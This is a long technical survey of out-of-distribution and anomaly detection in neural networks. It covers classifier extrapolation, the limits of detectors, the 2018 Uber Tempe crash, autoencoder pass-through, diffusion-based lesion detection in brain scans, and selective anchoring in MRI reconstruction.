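Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found instead that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved toward the *optimal constant solution*. This is the single answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% for each, so confidence falls as predictions approach it.

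Kang and colleagues tested image and text models on eight datasets with three kinds of loss. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small separate model to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the predictions came to the constant answer. Features of unfamiliar inputs matched the weights of later layers poorly and shrank from layer to layer. The output then depended mostly on the biases, which on their own produced nearly the constant answer. They also found exceptions, including inputs that an attacker had altered.

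The two results mostly concern different kinds of change. Scaling an input up makes the signal inside the network larger, while rotating a digit or adding noise to a photograph tends to make it smaller. Distance from the training data clearly isn't enough to predict confidence. Hein and colleagues' ordinary network was more confident about smoothed noise than about CIFAR-100 objects, and its confidence in both cases was far above the 10% that full reversion would give.

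Reversion doesn't always produce a visible warning either. If 95% of the X-rays in a training set are normal, the constant answer is "normal" with 95% confidence, so an unfamiliar image that triggers reversion will look like a routine negative.

Kang and colleagues made models more cautious by using their tendency to revert to a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks to predict rewards, which were 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4), so a network that reverts to the constant answer will abstain.

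### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas won't fix detectors built on ordinary classifiers. Feature-based scores measure whether an input has unusual features, and logit-based scores measure whether the classifier's prediction is uncertain among the known labels. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, so both kinds of score can miss inputs from a new distribution and flag inputs from the training distribution.

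Networks are less certain about familiar images that are hard to label, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the familiar images, logit-based scores distinguished them from images of new classes with an AUROC of around 60%. Networks are also often certain about new inputs. The researchers tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, and on average the logit-based scores also accepted more than 60% of the new ones. On pictures of striped textures, all the methods performed at about chance level.

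To test how well features can distinguish familiar images from new ones, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an "oracle", on labelled features from both. A real detector can't be trained this way because it wouldn't have examples of the new inputs in advance. The researchers call the oracle's remaining error "irreducible error". Even DINOv2, a large model pretrained on internet-scale data, had an irreducible error of more than 5% on new classes close to those in ImageNet.

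A second source of error is features that do not help distinguish familiar images from new ones. Using only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one set of new images made detection worse on others, so an engineer could not choose them without knowing what kind of new images the classifier would receive.

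The usual remedies also have limits:

- **More than one model.** With more training data, the models in an ensemble agree more closely, even about inputs unlike any of those data. In a test of a similar method with three classes, detection worsened as the training set grew.
- **Training on outliers.** Teaching a network to be uncertain about a set of unrelated images improved detection of most new classes. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the network should still recognise.
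- **An "anything else" class.** Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Modeling each input's probability is not enough either. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and new ones a bell curve around 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar values assigns −2 and 2 equal probability density, although 2 is much more likely to be new. Using this density to detect new values gives an AUROC of about 86%, while flagging high values gives 92%. Li and colleagues use this example to show that a worse model of the training data can be better at detecting new inputs.

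The argument is strongest for feature collapse, because no score can recover a difference that the features don't contain. But the oracle's limit is less exact than "irreducible" suggests, because the oracle is linear and uses only the final features. A more flexible detector might do better, as might an activation monitor that uses earlier layers. COSTARR appeared a month later and isn't a direct reply, but it shows that existing scores leave some useful information in the final features unused. On ImageNet, it outperformed earlier methods across five network architectures. Li and colleagues had tried a simpler combination, the Mahalanobis distance plus the maximum softmax probability, and found that it helped only on some models and datasets.

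It also matters whether a new kind of input should be flagged at all. Li and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from a second dataset, which is no better than chance. But those examples pose the same task with the same labels, so if the model handled them correctly, there would be little reason to flag them. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should cope with a change or report it.

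### Close and distant inputs

Benchmarks distinguish *far-OOD* inputs, such as textures shown to a classifier of objects, from *near-OOD* inputs, which are new classes from the same general domain. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that distance-based detectors work well on far-OOD inputs but much less well on near-OOD ones. They attribute part of the difficulty to a few training images with extreme features. These images lie far from most familiar images but close to some new ones, so a new input near one of them can look normal.

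One method limits each stored feature to a range around its average. On a network trained on ImageNet, this reduced a nearest-neighbour detector's rate of wrongly accepting near-OOD plant photographs by 5.65 percentage points, without harming its results on textures. An earlier method that combined nearest-neighbour distance with a classifier score improved near-OOD detection but made far-OOD detection worse.

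Li and colleagues compared twelve models of different sizes and found that larger models gained more features useful for detecting near-OOD inputs, but at what the researchers call an extremely slow rate. At every size, the best available detector performed well below the oracle. A high score on textures or noise is therefore little evidence that a detector will notice an unfamiliar disease or an unusual road user.

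### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Highway Accident Report* describes how the system labelled her in the last seconds before the crash. The system's labels were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", which was for unknown objects.

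| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
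| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected her in good time, from about 350 feet away. But whenever her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and so usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new history of positions to build up, the software predicted her path from that history and the typical goal of that kind of object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally follow the lane, so the software predicted that she would too, although she was walking across the lanes the whole time.

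The system never labelled her as a pedestrian. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software didn't assign pedestrians a goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian. Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, so the situation was foreseeable.

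Several times, the system labelled her "other" instead of assigning her to a familiar class, which amounts to detecting an unknown object. But this made its prediction less cautious, because the software assigned no goal to unknown objects and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

Several other failures turned the bad predictions into a fatal crash. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added over concerns about false alarms. It then did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to when the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In a closed-course reconstruction, a standard model of the same car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

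The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one and rarely checked what they were doing. The contributing factors the NTSB listed included Uber's poor safety culture, weak state oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross, possibly while impaired by drugs.

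After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a revised version and reported that the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That version included other changes, so the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

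## When does the gap between an input and its reconstruction reveal an anomaly?

Unlike a classifier's label, an autoencoder's output has the same form as its input, so a program can compare the two pixel by pixel. This makes projection useful for finding anomalies. If the model replaces a crack with smooth metal, the difference between the input and the output shows where the crack is.

To build such a detector, engineers train an autoencoder to reproduce only normal examples, then pass each new input through it. They compute the residual and use either its squared length to score the whole input or its separate values to map suspicious pixels. They then set a threshold, often using normal examples held back from training. For instance, if 95% of these have a residual below 0.02, a threshold of 0.02 will give a false alarm on about one normal input in twenty. The method needs no examples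 of anomalies, which makes it attractive to factories and hospitals, where faults and diseases are rare and varied.

The gap between an input and its reconstruction reveals an anomaly only if the model changes the anomaly and leaves everything else alone. If the model reproduces a crack in metal, there is no residual at the crack. If it smooths away the metal's ordinary grain, there are residuals everywhere, and engineers must raise the threshold so high that small cracks fall below it. Engineers can use normal examples to estimate how many false alarms to expect, but not how many anomalies the detector will miss.

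### Zero error far from the data

Bouman and Heskes proved that a linear autoencoder can miss anomalies at any distance from its training data. Such a model learns the same flat surface as principal component analysis. Let the columns of a matrix *V* be perpendicular unit vectors that span this surface. With the data centred on zero, the model reconstructs an input *x*, written as a row of numbers, as *xVV*ᵀ. Now take any point on the surface, *a* = *cV*ᵀ, where *c* is a list of coordinates. Because *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix,

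*aVV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ*VV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ = *a*,

so the error is zero however large *c* is. To get far from every training point, start at the outer edge of the data and move outward along the surface. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from the starting example is at least the distance moved. The thermometer reading (10,10) is a point of this kind. A trained encoder and decoder need not contain *V* itself, but at the optimum they equal *VC* and *C*⁻¹*V*ᵀ for some invertible matrix *C*, which cancels.

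Nonlinear networks can behave in the same way. Far enough from the data, a ReLU network follows a single linear rule, as in the proof about overconfident classifiers. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders to compress two-dimensional points into a single number. A ReLU network trained on one cluster of 100 points reconstructed some points far outside the cluster more accurately than many points inside it. A ReLU network trained on two clusters also had a region of low error in the empty space between them. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, avoided most of the distant failures but not the one between the clusters.

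For images, the researchers trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, with a latent representation of two numbers. They decoded a grid of latent points into images and passed each image through the whole autoencoder. One image that resembled none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the errors on its training images were all at least 1.61.

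The researchers searched for failures, so these results show that such images exist but not how often a real anomaly would resemble one. Whether the failures appeared depended on the random starting weights, the choice of digits and even the number of passes through the training data. An engineer with only normal examples can't tell from the detector's ordinary performance whether it has such failures. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for them before relying on the detector.

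### Why an autoencoder copies what it has never seen

One proposed cause of pass-through is an *identity shortcut*, in which the network learns to copy any input instead of learning what normal examples look like. Bouman and Heskes cite a reply by Cai and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that a sufficiently narrow latent space prevents this. That seems right, since a decoder that receives two numbers can't reproduce every possible image. But the digit experiments used a code that narrow and still had failures. Narrowing the code limits which images the decoder can produce, but doesn't ensure that they are all normal.

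The results in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) also count against a pure identity shortcut. An ordinary autoencoder trained on handwritten digits could reconstruct a blank black image, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits, but not a shirt. This better fits a second explanation, that autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies that share low-level features with normal data, such as letters made of the same kind of strokes as digits. The blank image may need another explanation. One proposal is that unfamiliar inputs sometimes produce weaker activity inside the network, which makes them easy to reconstruct.

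A third cause, interpolation, accounts for the blend of 0 and 1. Because the decoder is continuous, its output passes through intermediate images as the code moves from one cluster to the other. All of these causes probably operate, in different networks and for different anomalies. A narrower code helps mainly with the first cause, and it loses detail in normal images.

### Raising the error where the model reconstructs too much

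Ordinary training lowers the error on normal examples and puts no pressure on the error elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues' *normalized autoencoder* adds that pressure by turning the reconstruction error *E*(*x*) into a probability density:

*p*(*x*) = exp(−*E*(*x*)/*T*)/Ω

Here *T* is a constant and Ω is the number that makes the total probability equal one. An input with a low error has a high density. Since the total is fixed, assigning density to anomalies leaves less for the training data.

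Suppose only three inputs exist, a normal one with an error of 1 and two anomalies with errors of 1 and 5. With *T* = 1, the model assigns the first anomaly a probability of 49.5%, although that anomaly never occurs in training. Raising its error to 5 would increase the normal input's probability from 49.5% to 96.5%. Training to make the normal data as probable as possible therefore raises the error on the anomaly.

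Real images are too numerous to list, so each training step draws samples from the model's density. It then lowers the reconstruction error on training examples and raises it on the samples. An anomaly that the model reconstructs well has a high density, so it should appear among the samples and have its error raised.

The remedy depends on how well the sampler finds regions of low error. The usual method takes small random steps toward lower error. If it starts at training examples and takes only a few steps, it never reaches distant regions of low error. Yoon and colleagues instead start from images that the decoder can produce, where the error already tends to be low. They report much better detection of outliers, but anomalies can still go undetected in regions the sampler never visits.

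### Why not use probability directly?

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an input is probable, but flagging inputs with a low *likelihood*, the density that a model assigns to them, can also fail badly. *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Heer, Postels and colleagues, 2021) recounts a 2019 finding by Nalisnick and co-authors that generative models can assign higher likelihoods to OOD inputs than to inputs from their own training distribution.

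Even a perfect model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to typical training images. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each following an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-likelihood is a constant minus half the sum of the squared pixel values, so a typical training image scores about 5,000 below the constant. New images with the same mean but a variance of 0.1 score only about 500 below it. A uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0, has the highest likelihood of all, although the training distribution practically never produces one. Noisy images have almost all the probability because there are so many more of them than nearly uniform ones.

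This reasoning leads to tests of *typicality*, which compare an input's likelihood with those of training examples and flag the input if its likelihood is too high or too low. They would catch the grey image but miss an anomaly whose likelihood happened to be ordinary.

Density also depends on how the data are stored, as Yoon and colleagues mention. If brightness *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has the same density. Storing *y* = *x*² instead makes the density at *x* = 0.1 ten times the density at *x* = 1. The pictures are the same, but a detector based on density now ranks them differently. Other researchers attribute detection errors to what models learn, and suggest that familiar low-level features raise the likelihood of unfamiliar images.

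Heer and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on brain scans and then gave it handwritten digits and random noise. A VAE encodes each input as a distribution over possible codes. Its training objective, a lower bound on the log-likelihood, combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for distributions that are far from a standard bell curve. The penalty alone had an AUROC of 0% for detecting the digits and noise, because it was lower for them than for healthy brains. The reconstruction error had an AUROC of 100% for both. The encoder had projected the unfamiliar inputs onto familiar codes, and only comparing the reconstructions with the original images revealed this.

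### Detection as projection

Bauer (2026), in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, dispenses with probability and begins with a geometric requirement. A model *f* should satisfy

*f*(*x*) = *x* if and only if *x* is normal.

The model should leave normal inputs unchanged and alter all others, so that the normal inputs are exactly its *fixed points* (the points a function maps to themselves). Standard training rewards faithful copies of normal inputs but doesn't penalize faithful copies of anomalies, which is why anomalies can pass through unchanged.

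Bauer trains a network to repair normal images that have been deliberately damaged. The program blends a texture from an unrelated collection into random regions of each image, at varying opacity, and the network learns to return the undamaged image. The loss gives equal weight to restoring the damaged regions and preserving the rest. The network doesn't need a narrow code to keep it from copying its input, because copying no longer achieves a low loss.

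The ideal model in this account changes as few pixels as possible, which Bauer calls a *conservative projection*. This differs from moving the input the shortest distance. Suppose three thermometers in one room read (3,3,1). The nearest point at which all three agree is about (2.3, 2.3, 2.3), which leaves a residual on every thermometer. Changing as few readings as possible gives (3,3,3), which correctly leaves a residual only on the third.

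A theorem describes how a sufficiently flexible network with the lowest possible training loss reconstructs a damaged input. The network leaves the normal pixels *N* unchanged and replaces the damaged pixels *A* with the average of what normal images contain there, given the surroundings and the way the damage was made. As with denoisers, this is because the mean is the best single answer under squared error. Every normal image compatible with the input has the same values in *N*, so the mean there equals the input.

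The theorem's first assumption is that an input can be divided into normal and damaged parts in only one way. With only two thermometers, reading (3,1), either could be at fault, and the smallest change could produce (3,3) or (1,1). Bauer acknowledges this ambiguity but expects it to be minor in detailed images.

Averaging can also hide an anomaly. If a component is always either red or blue, equally often, and a patch covers it completely, the best restoration is purple. A component that really is purple might then pass through unchanged, just as 0 did in the denoiser for the values +1 and −1. Bauer considers this effect small in practice, and a blurred restoration is enough to reveal most defects because it still differs from them.

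More important for practical use, the theorem covers only the kinds of damage that occur in training, such as pasted textures, which differ from real scratches. Bauer argues that the network generalises because it does best by ignoring the damage and rebuilding the region from its surroundings. Training on faint, nearly transparent damage also makes it correct small departures from the manifold, so applying it repeatedly should bring an input steadily closer to a normal image. The proofs for this part rest on further assumptions about the damage, and Bauer describes them as preliminary. The evidence that real defects behave like artificial ones is therefore mostly experimental.

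That evidence is strong for industrial inspection. Bauer trained a separate model for each of 27 product and material categories in two benchmarks, MVTec AD and VisA. On MVTec AD, the models distinguished defective from normal images with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 63.0% for a standard autoencoder. Several other recent methods also exceed 99% on that benchmark, so VisA is more informative. The table includes PBAS, a competing method that creates artificial anomalies to learn a boundary around normal data.

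| VisA results | Image AUROC | Average precision for pixels | Overlap with defect regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoder | 54.9% | 17.4% | 61.1% |
| PBAS | 97.7% | 47.6% | 97.1% |
| Bauer's model | 98.5% | 53.8% | 82.2% |

Average precision is higher when a detector ranks defective pixels above normal ones. The model does much worse than PBAS on the last measure, which Bauer considers less trustworthy because it mostly depends on finding every defective region. An inspector who must catch every defect might disagree. The scores for recent competitors come from their own papers, so the test conditions varied somewhat.

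### Anomalies made of normal parts

Bauer's approach detects departures from what the surrounding pixels predict. A *logical anomaly* contains no such departures. For example, a box that should contain one bolt and one nut might contain two perfect bolts. Every edge and surface looks right, so the network has nothing to correct, and Bauer acknowledges that such anomalies may leave no residual.

No normal image shows two bolts, so an ideal model would change this one. The trained network relies on local structure, so its fixed points, the images it reproduces unchanged, include many that are locally normal but globally wrong. The patch mosaics of convolutional diffusion models have the same weakness.

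An input can be normal in itself and anomalous only in context. Two thermometers that both read 4 are consistent with each other, even if 4 is the wrong temperature for the cold store they are in. The same brain shrinkage may be healthy at age 85 but alarming at 50. Reconstruction can't reveal such an anomaly unless the model also receives the context.

### How much noise to add to a brain scan

Medical researchers use diffusion models for this kind of detection. They train a model on scans of healthy brains, add some noise to a patient's scan, and have the model remove the noise. If this works, the output shows the same brain without the *lesion* (the area of damaged tissue), and the difference between this output and the original scan shows where the lesion is.

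Adding too little noise leaves the lesion visible in the scan, and the model reproduces it. Too much noise also erases the patient's own folds and cavities. The model then generates plausible replacements, and the residual marks healthy anatomy as diseased. A small lesion and a small fold can be equally easy to erase, so there may be no noise level that removes the lesion and keeps the fold.

In *OpenMAP-HIE*, Kan, Jones and Oishi (2026) looked for brain injury in newborns who had been short of oxygen, using steps 75 to 199 of a 1,000-step noising process. At step 75, the noisy image is 0.97 times the scan plus 0.25 times random noise, and by step 199 the factors are 0.81 and 0.58. At each step, their method compares two estimates of the noise, one from the healthy-brain model alone and one from a version that also receives the original scan, rather than relying on one finished reconstruction.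 Acute injury slows the movement of water in tissue, so the method keeps only differences consistent with slower movement. It gives more weight to places where those differences persist across noise levels.

*CADD* (Lawry Aguila, Ijishakin and colleagues, 2025) limits reconstruction error in another way, by replacing only selected regions of a scan and keeping the rest of the original. It finds the regions where the model's denoising departs most from what the original scan implies, then replaces those where the departure is also extreme compared with healthy people. On healthy research scans, its average reconstruction error was 0.010, compared with 0.033 for a plain diffusion model.

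The gain in detection was smaller. The AUROC for distinguishing people with neurological diseases from healthy people rose from 54.6% to 60.5%, not far above chance. On hospital scans with tumours and strokes, where the researchers used the full amount of noise, the method reached 76.3%, while a simple VAE with blurrier reconstructions reached 80.6%. An accurate reconstruction can also reproduce the disease, and Lawry Aguila and colleagues suggest that their limit on how much the model may replace was too strict for large lesions.

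### Results by type of lesion

*Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies that appeared by December 2025. The usual measure of how well a detector outlines a lesion is the *Dice score*, twice the overlap between the marked area and the true lesion, divided by the sum of their sizes. If a lesion has 100 pixels and a detector marks 300, of which 80 are correct, the score is 160/400, or 0.4, compared with 1 for a perfect outline.

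Some studies chose the threshold that gave the highest Dice score on the test scans. A hospital couldn't do that, because it would already need to know where the lesions were, so the table lists these results separately.

| Type of lesion | Dice, threshold not tuned on test scans | Dice, threshold tuned on test scans |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 0.30–0.77 | 0.37–0.85 |
| Stroke | 0.15–0.33 | 0.23–0.42 |
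| Multiple sclerosis | 0.06–0.61 | 0.06–0.38 |
| White-matter hyperintensities (bright spots common in old age) | 0.13–0.57 | 0.13–0.43 |

The columns come from different studies and datasets, which is why tuning doesn't always appear to help. The ranges suggest that large, distinct tumours are easier than small or scattered lesions, although the same error in the outline also lowers the Dice score more for a small lesion. Models trained on labelled tumours now routinely score above 0.90 on a standard benchmark. Newer types of generative model haven't consistently improved results. Mahé and colleagues suggest that pass-through may be one reason, since a more expressive model can also reconstruct the tumour.

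Lesions occupy so few pixels that AUROC can make weak results look good. One autoencoder had a pixel-level AUROC of 88.6% for multiple sclerosis but a Dice score of only 0.17, even with a tuned threshold.

In Kan and colleagues' study of newborn scans, the average Dice score rose with lesion size, from 0.14 when lesions occupied less than 1% of the brain to 0.38 between 1% and 5% and 0.60 above that. The overall score was 0.28, the best of the unsupervised methods they tested, with thresholds tuned on the test scans. A much simpler method scored 0.58 with a fixed threshold. It compares each point of a scan with the average and spread at the same place in healthy newborns, and marks values at least two standard deviations below that average. Adding the diffusion model's evidence raised its score only to 0.60. When doctors know which measurement a disease changes and in which direction, a direct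 comparison with healthy people may work better than an elaborate reconstruction.

### Scans that are unusual for other reasons

A residual shows that something differs from the training data, and the difference need not be disease. Heer and colleagues trained their VAE on scans of 653 healthy people from one research project and tested it on a collection of scans from tumour patients, made with other machines and settings. Even on slices without a visible tumour, the reconstruction error distinguished the new collection from the old one with an AUROC of 84%. For slices with a tumour, the figure was 92%. (The tumour-free slices may not be entirely normal, since a tumour can distort the rest of the brain.)

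The researchers then tested how well the detector could pick out tumour slices from a mixture of healthy slices from both collections. The AUROC fell to 72%. Matching the brightness of the scans, a common correction, raised it only to 74%. They also tried the shape of the residual, expecting a tumour to concentrate the error in one place and a new scanner to spread it out. This did worse than the plain error, at 65%. Disagreement within an ensemble was the best score for recognising unfamiliar scans but reached only 62% at finding the tumours among them.

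Many published tests can't reveal this problem. In 11 of the 33 studies Mahé and colleagues reviewed, the healthy training images and the diseased test images came from the same dataset. The opposite error can also start in the training data, when supposedly healthy scans contain disease and the model learns to reproduce it. The review cites evidence that contamination of 3% can severely reduce detection. Lawry Aguila and colleagues suspect such contamination is why their model failed to remove some white-matter damage.

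Their model also receives each person's age and sex, so that it can reconstruct a healthy brain for someone of that age and sex. This raised the AUROC from 71.4% to 76.3% on the hospital scans but made almost no difference on two research datasets. For a VAE tested on people with memory problems and Alzheimer's disease, the same information lowered the AUROC from 58.0% to 55.8%. Ageing and Alzheimer's disease change the brain in overlapping ways, so a detector that ignores age may appear to work partly because it flags old brains.

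## Can image reconstruction erase a lesion that the scanner measured?

The detectors for brain scans start from a finished image, which a program computes from the indirect measurements an MRI or CT scanner records. If that program relies on a model trained mostly on healthy anatomy, it may make a lesion fainter or remove it from the image before the image reaches any doctor or detector.

Hospitals have good reasons to measure less. A shorter MRI scan is easier on the patient and frees the machine for others, and a lower CT dose exposes the patient to less radiation. The usual description of such a scan is

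*y* = *Ax* + ε

Here *x* is the image as a list of pixel values, *A* is a matrix that describes how the scanner turns an image into measurements, ε is noise, and *y* is the recorded data. When *y* contains fewer numbers than *x*, many images fit the data equally well, and the program needs a prior to choose among them.

### What the measurements determine

Suppose an image has only two pixels, both equal to 2 in healthy tissue, and the scanner records only their sum, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. A lesion that changes the image to (3,3) is clearly detectable because it raises the sum from 4 to 6, but one that changes the image to (3,1) is undetectable because the sum stays at 4.

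Suppose the scanner also records the difference between the two pixels, but at a hundredth of its strength and with the same noise. The lesion (3,1) changes this reading by 0.02, far less than the noise. Multiplying the reading by 100 restores the difference to 2 but also raises the noise from 0.1 to 10.

The *singular value decomposition*, a standard way to factor a matrix, does the same for a real scanner. It splits the image into components, each a fixed pattern of pixels with a strength *s*. Dividing a component's reading by *s* gives its true size plus noise of variance σ²/*s*², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. Components therefore range from well measured at large *s* to weakly measured at small *s*. Those with *s* = 0 make up the *null space*, and the data contain no information about them.

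An MRI scanner records the image's spatial frequencies (k-space) line by line. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. If the scanner records 64 of 256 lines, three-quarters of the components are in the null space. A tumour usually contributes to both recorded and skipped lines, so the scanner measures part of its signal.

### Contradicting the data and filling in the gaps

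Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, use this split to define hallucinations, meaning false structures that come from the prior. They first compute a cautious image from the well-measured components alone, with everything else set to zero. A learned reconstruction should agree with this image in those components, and subtracting one from the other shows where it doesn't. In the two-pixel example, a program that returns (2.2, 2.2) for a recorded sum of 6 contradicts the data, and anyone with the data can find the error without knowing the true anatomy. (Some of the difference may come from how the two methods handle noise.)

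Comparing the output with the scanner's measurements can't reveal errors in the null space, the part of the image that the scanner doesn't measure. If the scanner records only the sum of two pixels, for example, a true image of (3,1) and an output of (2,2) both match the recorded 4. Bhadra and colleagues need the true image to map these errors, which is available in simulations but not in hospitals.

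Researchers tested a U-Net, a common type of image-to-image network, on simulated MRI scans with only a third of the usual lines of measurements. They trained it on 2,500 images of adult brains. On other adult images, the network made smaller errors in the null space, the part of the image that the measurements don't capture, than two methods that use no training images. On images of children from an epilepsy dataset, it lost this advantage and added false structures. The children's images also came from different scanners, so age may not be the only cause.

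Software can avoid erasing a well-measured lesion by forcing the image to agree with the scanner's data. But the data contain noise, which exact agreement copies into the image.

### Selective anchoring

In *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly*, Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues (2026) propose enforcing agreement only where the measurements are reliable. Their method works with *samplers*, programs that draw several possible images from a diffusion model or similar generative model. The average of these images is the reconstruction, and their spread is its uncertainty. To find tumours, a detector subtracts an estimate of the patient's healthy anatomy from the reconstruction and divides the result by the uncertainty.

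Existing samplers can spoil this calculation in two ways. Some only steer the image toward the measurements, which lets the prior weaken a lesion. Others make every sample match the measurements exactly, so all the samples contain the same noise. Their spread then understates the uncertainty, so small errors in healthy tissue look significant.

*Selective anchoring* first computes a ratio *r* for each measured component by dividing its variance among normal images by the noise variance of its reading. If *r* exceeds a cutoff κ of at least 1, the method holds the component at its measured value. The generative model supplies all other components, including those in the null space.

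The method uses the ratio *r* because the prior in a Gaussian denoiser keeps only *r*/(1 + *r*) of a departure from normal. At *r* = 9, using the reading directly avoids a 10% loss of the lesion's signal and, in the Gaussian case, increases the variance by only 11%. At *r* = 0.5, using the reading directly would triple the variance, so the method relies on the model for that component.

The held readings are still noisy, and the researchers account for this in one of two ways. *Deterministic anchoring* gives every sample the same held values and adds the known noise variance to the detector's calculation. *Stochastic anchoring* adds fresh noise to the readings for each sample, so the spread across samples includes the noise. If *A* and the noise level are known and the noise is Gaussian, the held values are correct on average over repeated scans, and their 90% intervals contain the true values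 90% of the time, whatever the generative model has learned. This guarantee doesn't cover whole pixels, because each pixel mixes held and generated components.

### The MRI test

For the main test, Tricard and colleagues used images of real brain tumours that experts had outlined to simulate MRI scans with 64 of 256 lines. They trained the generative models on slices without tumours. They used data from 21 patients to choose settings and thresholds, then tested on 661 tumour slices and 701 healthy slices from 60 other patients.

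The researchers ran eight samplers with and without anchoring and drew 16 samples each time. Two, conditional flow matching and EDM, use networks trained to start from a rough reconstruction. The other six share one model of healthy brains and use the measurements during sampling.

To estimate the healthy anatomy, the researchers made a rough image from the same measurements and had the healthy-brain model redraw alternate 16-millimetre squares, then the squares between them. This step uses no tumour outlines. They set each threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on healthy slices from the first group of patients and kept it fixed for the test. The table gives averages over the eight samplers, with deterministic anchoring.

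| Measure | Without anchoring | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of tumour slices detected) | 20.2% | 44.1% |
| False alarms on healthy slices | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| AUROC | 78.4% | 84.6% |
| Tumour contrast retained | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Structural similarity to the true image | 0.950 | 0.804 |

Stochastic anchoring raised sensitivity less, to 37.6%. Deterministic anchoring also raised the AUROC of a different detector, KLIP, from 83.7% to 93.7%. KLIP needs no estimate of healthy anatomy.

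Even without anchoring, the samplers kept 89–93% of the contrast between tumour and surroundings, so they had not "healed" most of these tumours, despite the paper's title. Anchoring added only about one point of contrast, and most of the gain in detection probably came from better estimates of uncertainty. Without anchoring, the sampler DDNM, which forces its samples to match the measurements, kept 93% of tumour contrast but detected only 2.3% of tumours. Its 90% intervals contained the true values of the held components only 32% of the time. Overconfidence about healthy tissue forces the detection threshold so high that most tumours fall below it. With anchoring, DDNM's sensitivity rose to 43.5%. EDM, whose intervals were already accurate, improved only from 41.3% to 45.1%. Tricard and colleagues caution that no single mechanism explains the results for all eight samplers.

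Erasure was worse in the CT test, which used chest scans with artificial lesions inserted. Flow matching and EDM kept only 61–62% of lesion contrast, and anchoring raised this to 78–79%. Erasure also increased with noise, as the shrinkage formula predicts. In MRI with eight times the normal noise, the four samplers tested kept 72–84% of tumour contrast, and stochastic anchoring restored 1.8 to 10 percentage points.

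Including tumours in the training data can help too. When 66% of the training slices contained tumours, five samplers retained 2.3 to 5 points more tumour contrast at normal noise, a larger gain than each got from stochastic anchoring. They also recovered more of the tumours' unmeasured signal, 66–76% compared with 57–70% before. Anchoring doesn't directly protect this signal, but it needs no examples of disease.

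### Limits of the result

Small tumours remained hard to find with anchoring. At a threshold that allowed one false mark per four slices, anchoring raised sensitivity from 6.9% to 10.1% for tumours of 11–23 mm and from 71.9% to 79.3% for those of 45 mm or more.

The estimate of healthy anatomy may limit detection more than the reconstruction does. When the researchers built this estimate from the true image and the experts' tumour outlines, the AUROC was nearly perfect even without anchoring, but no hospital would have those inputs.

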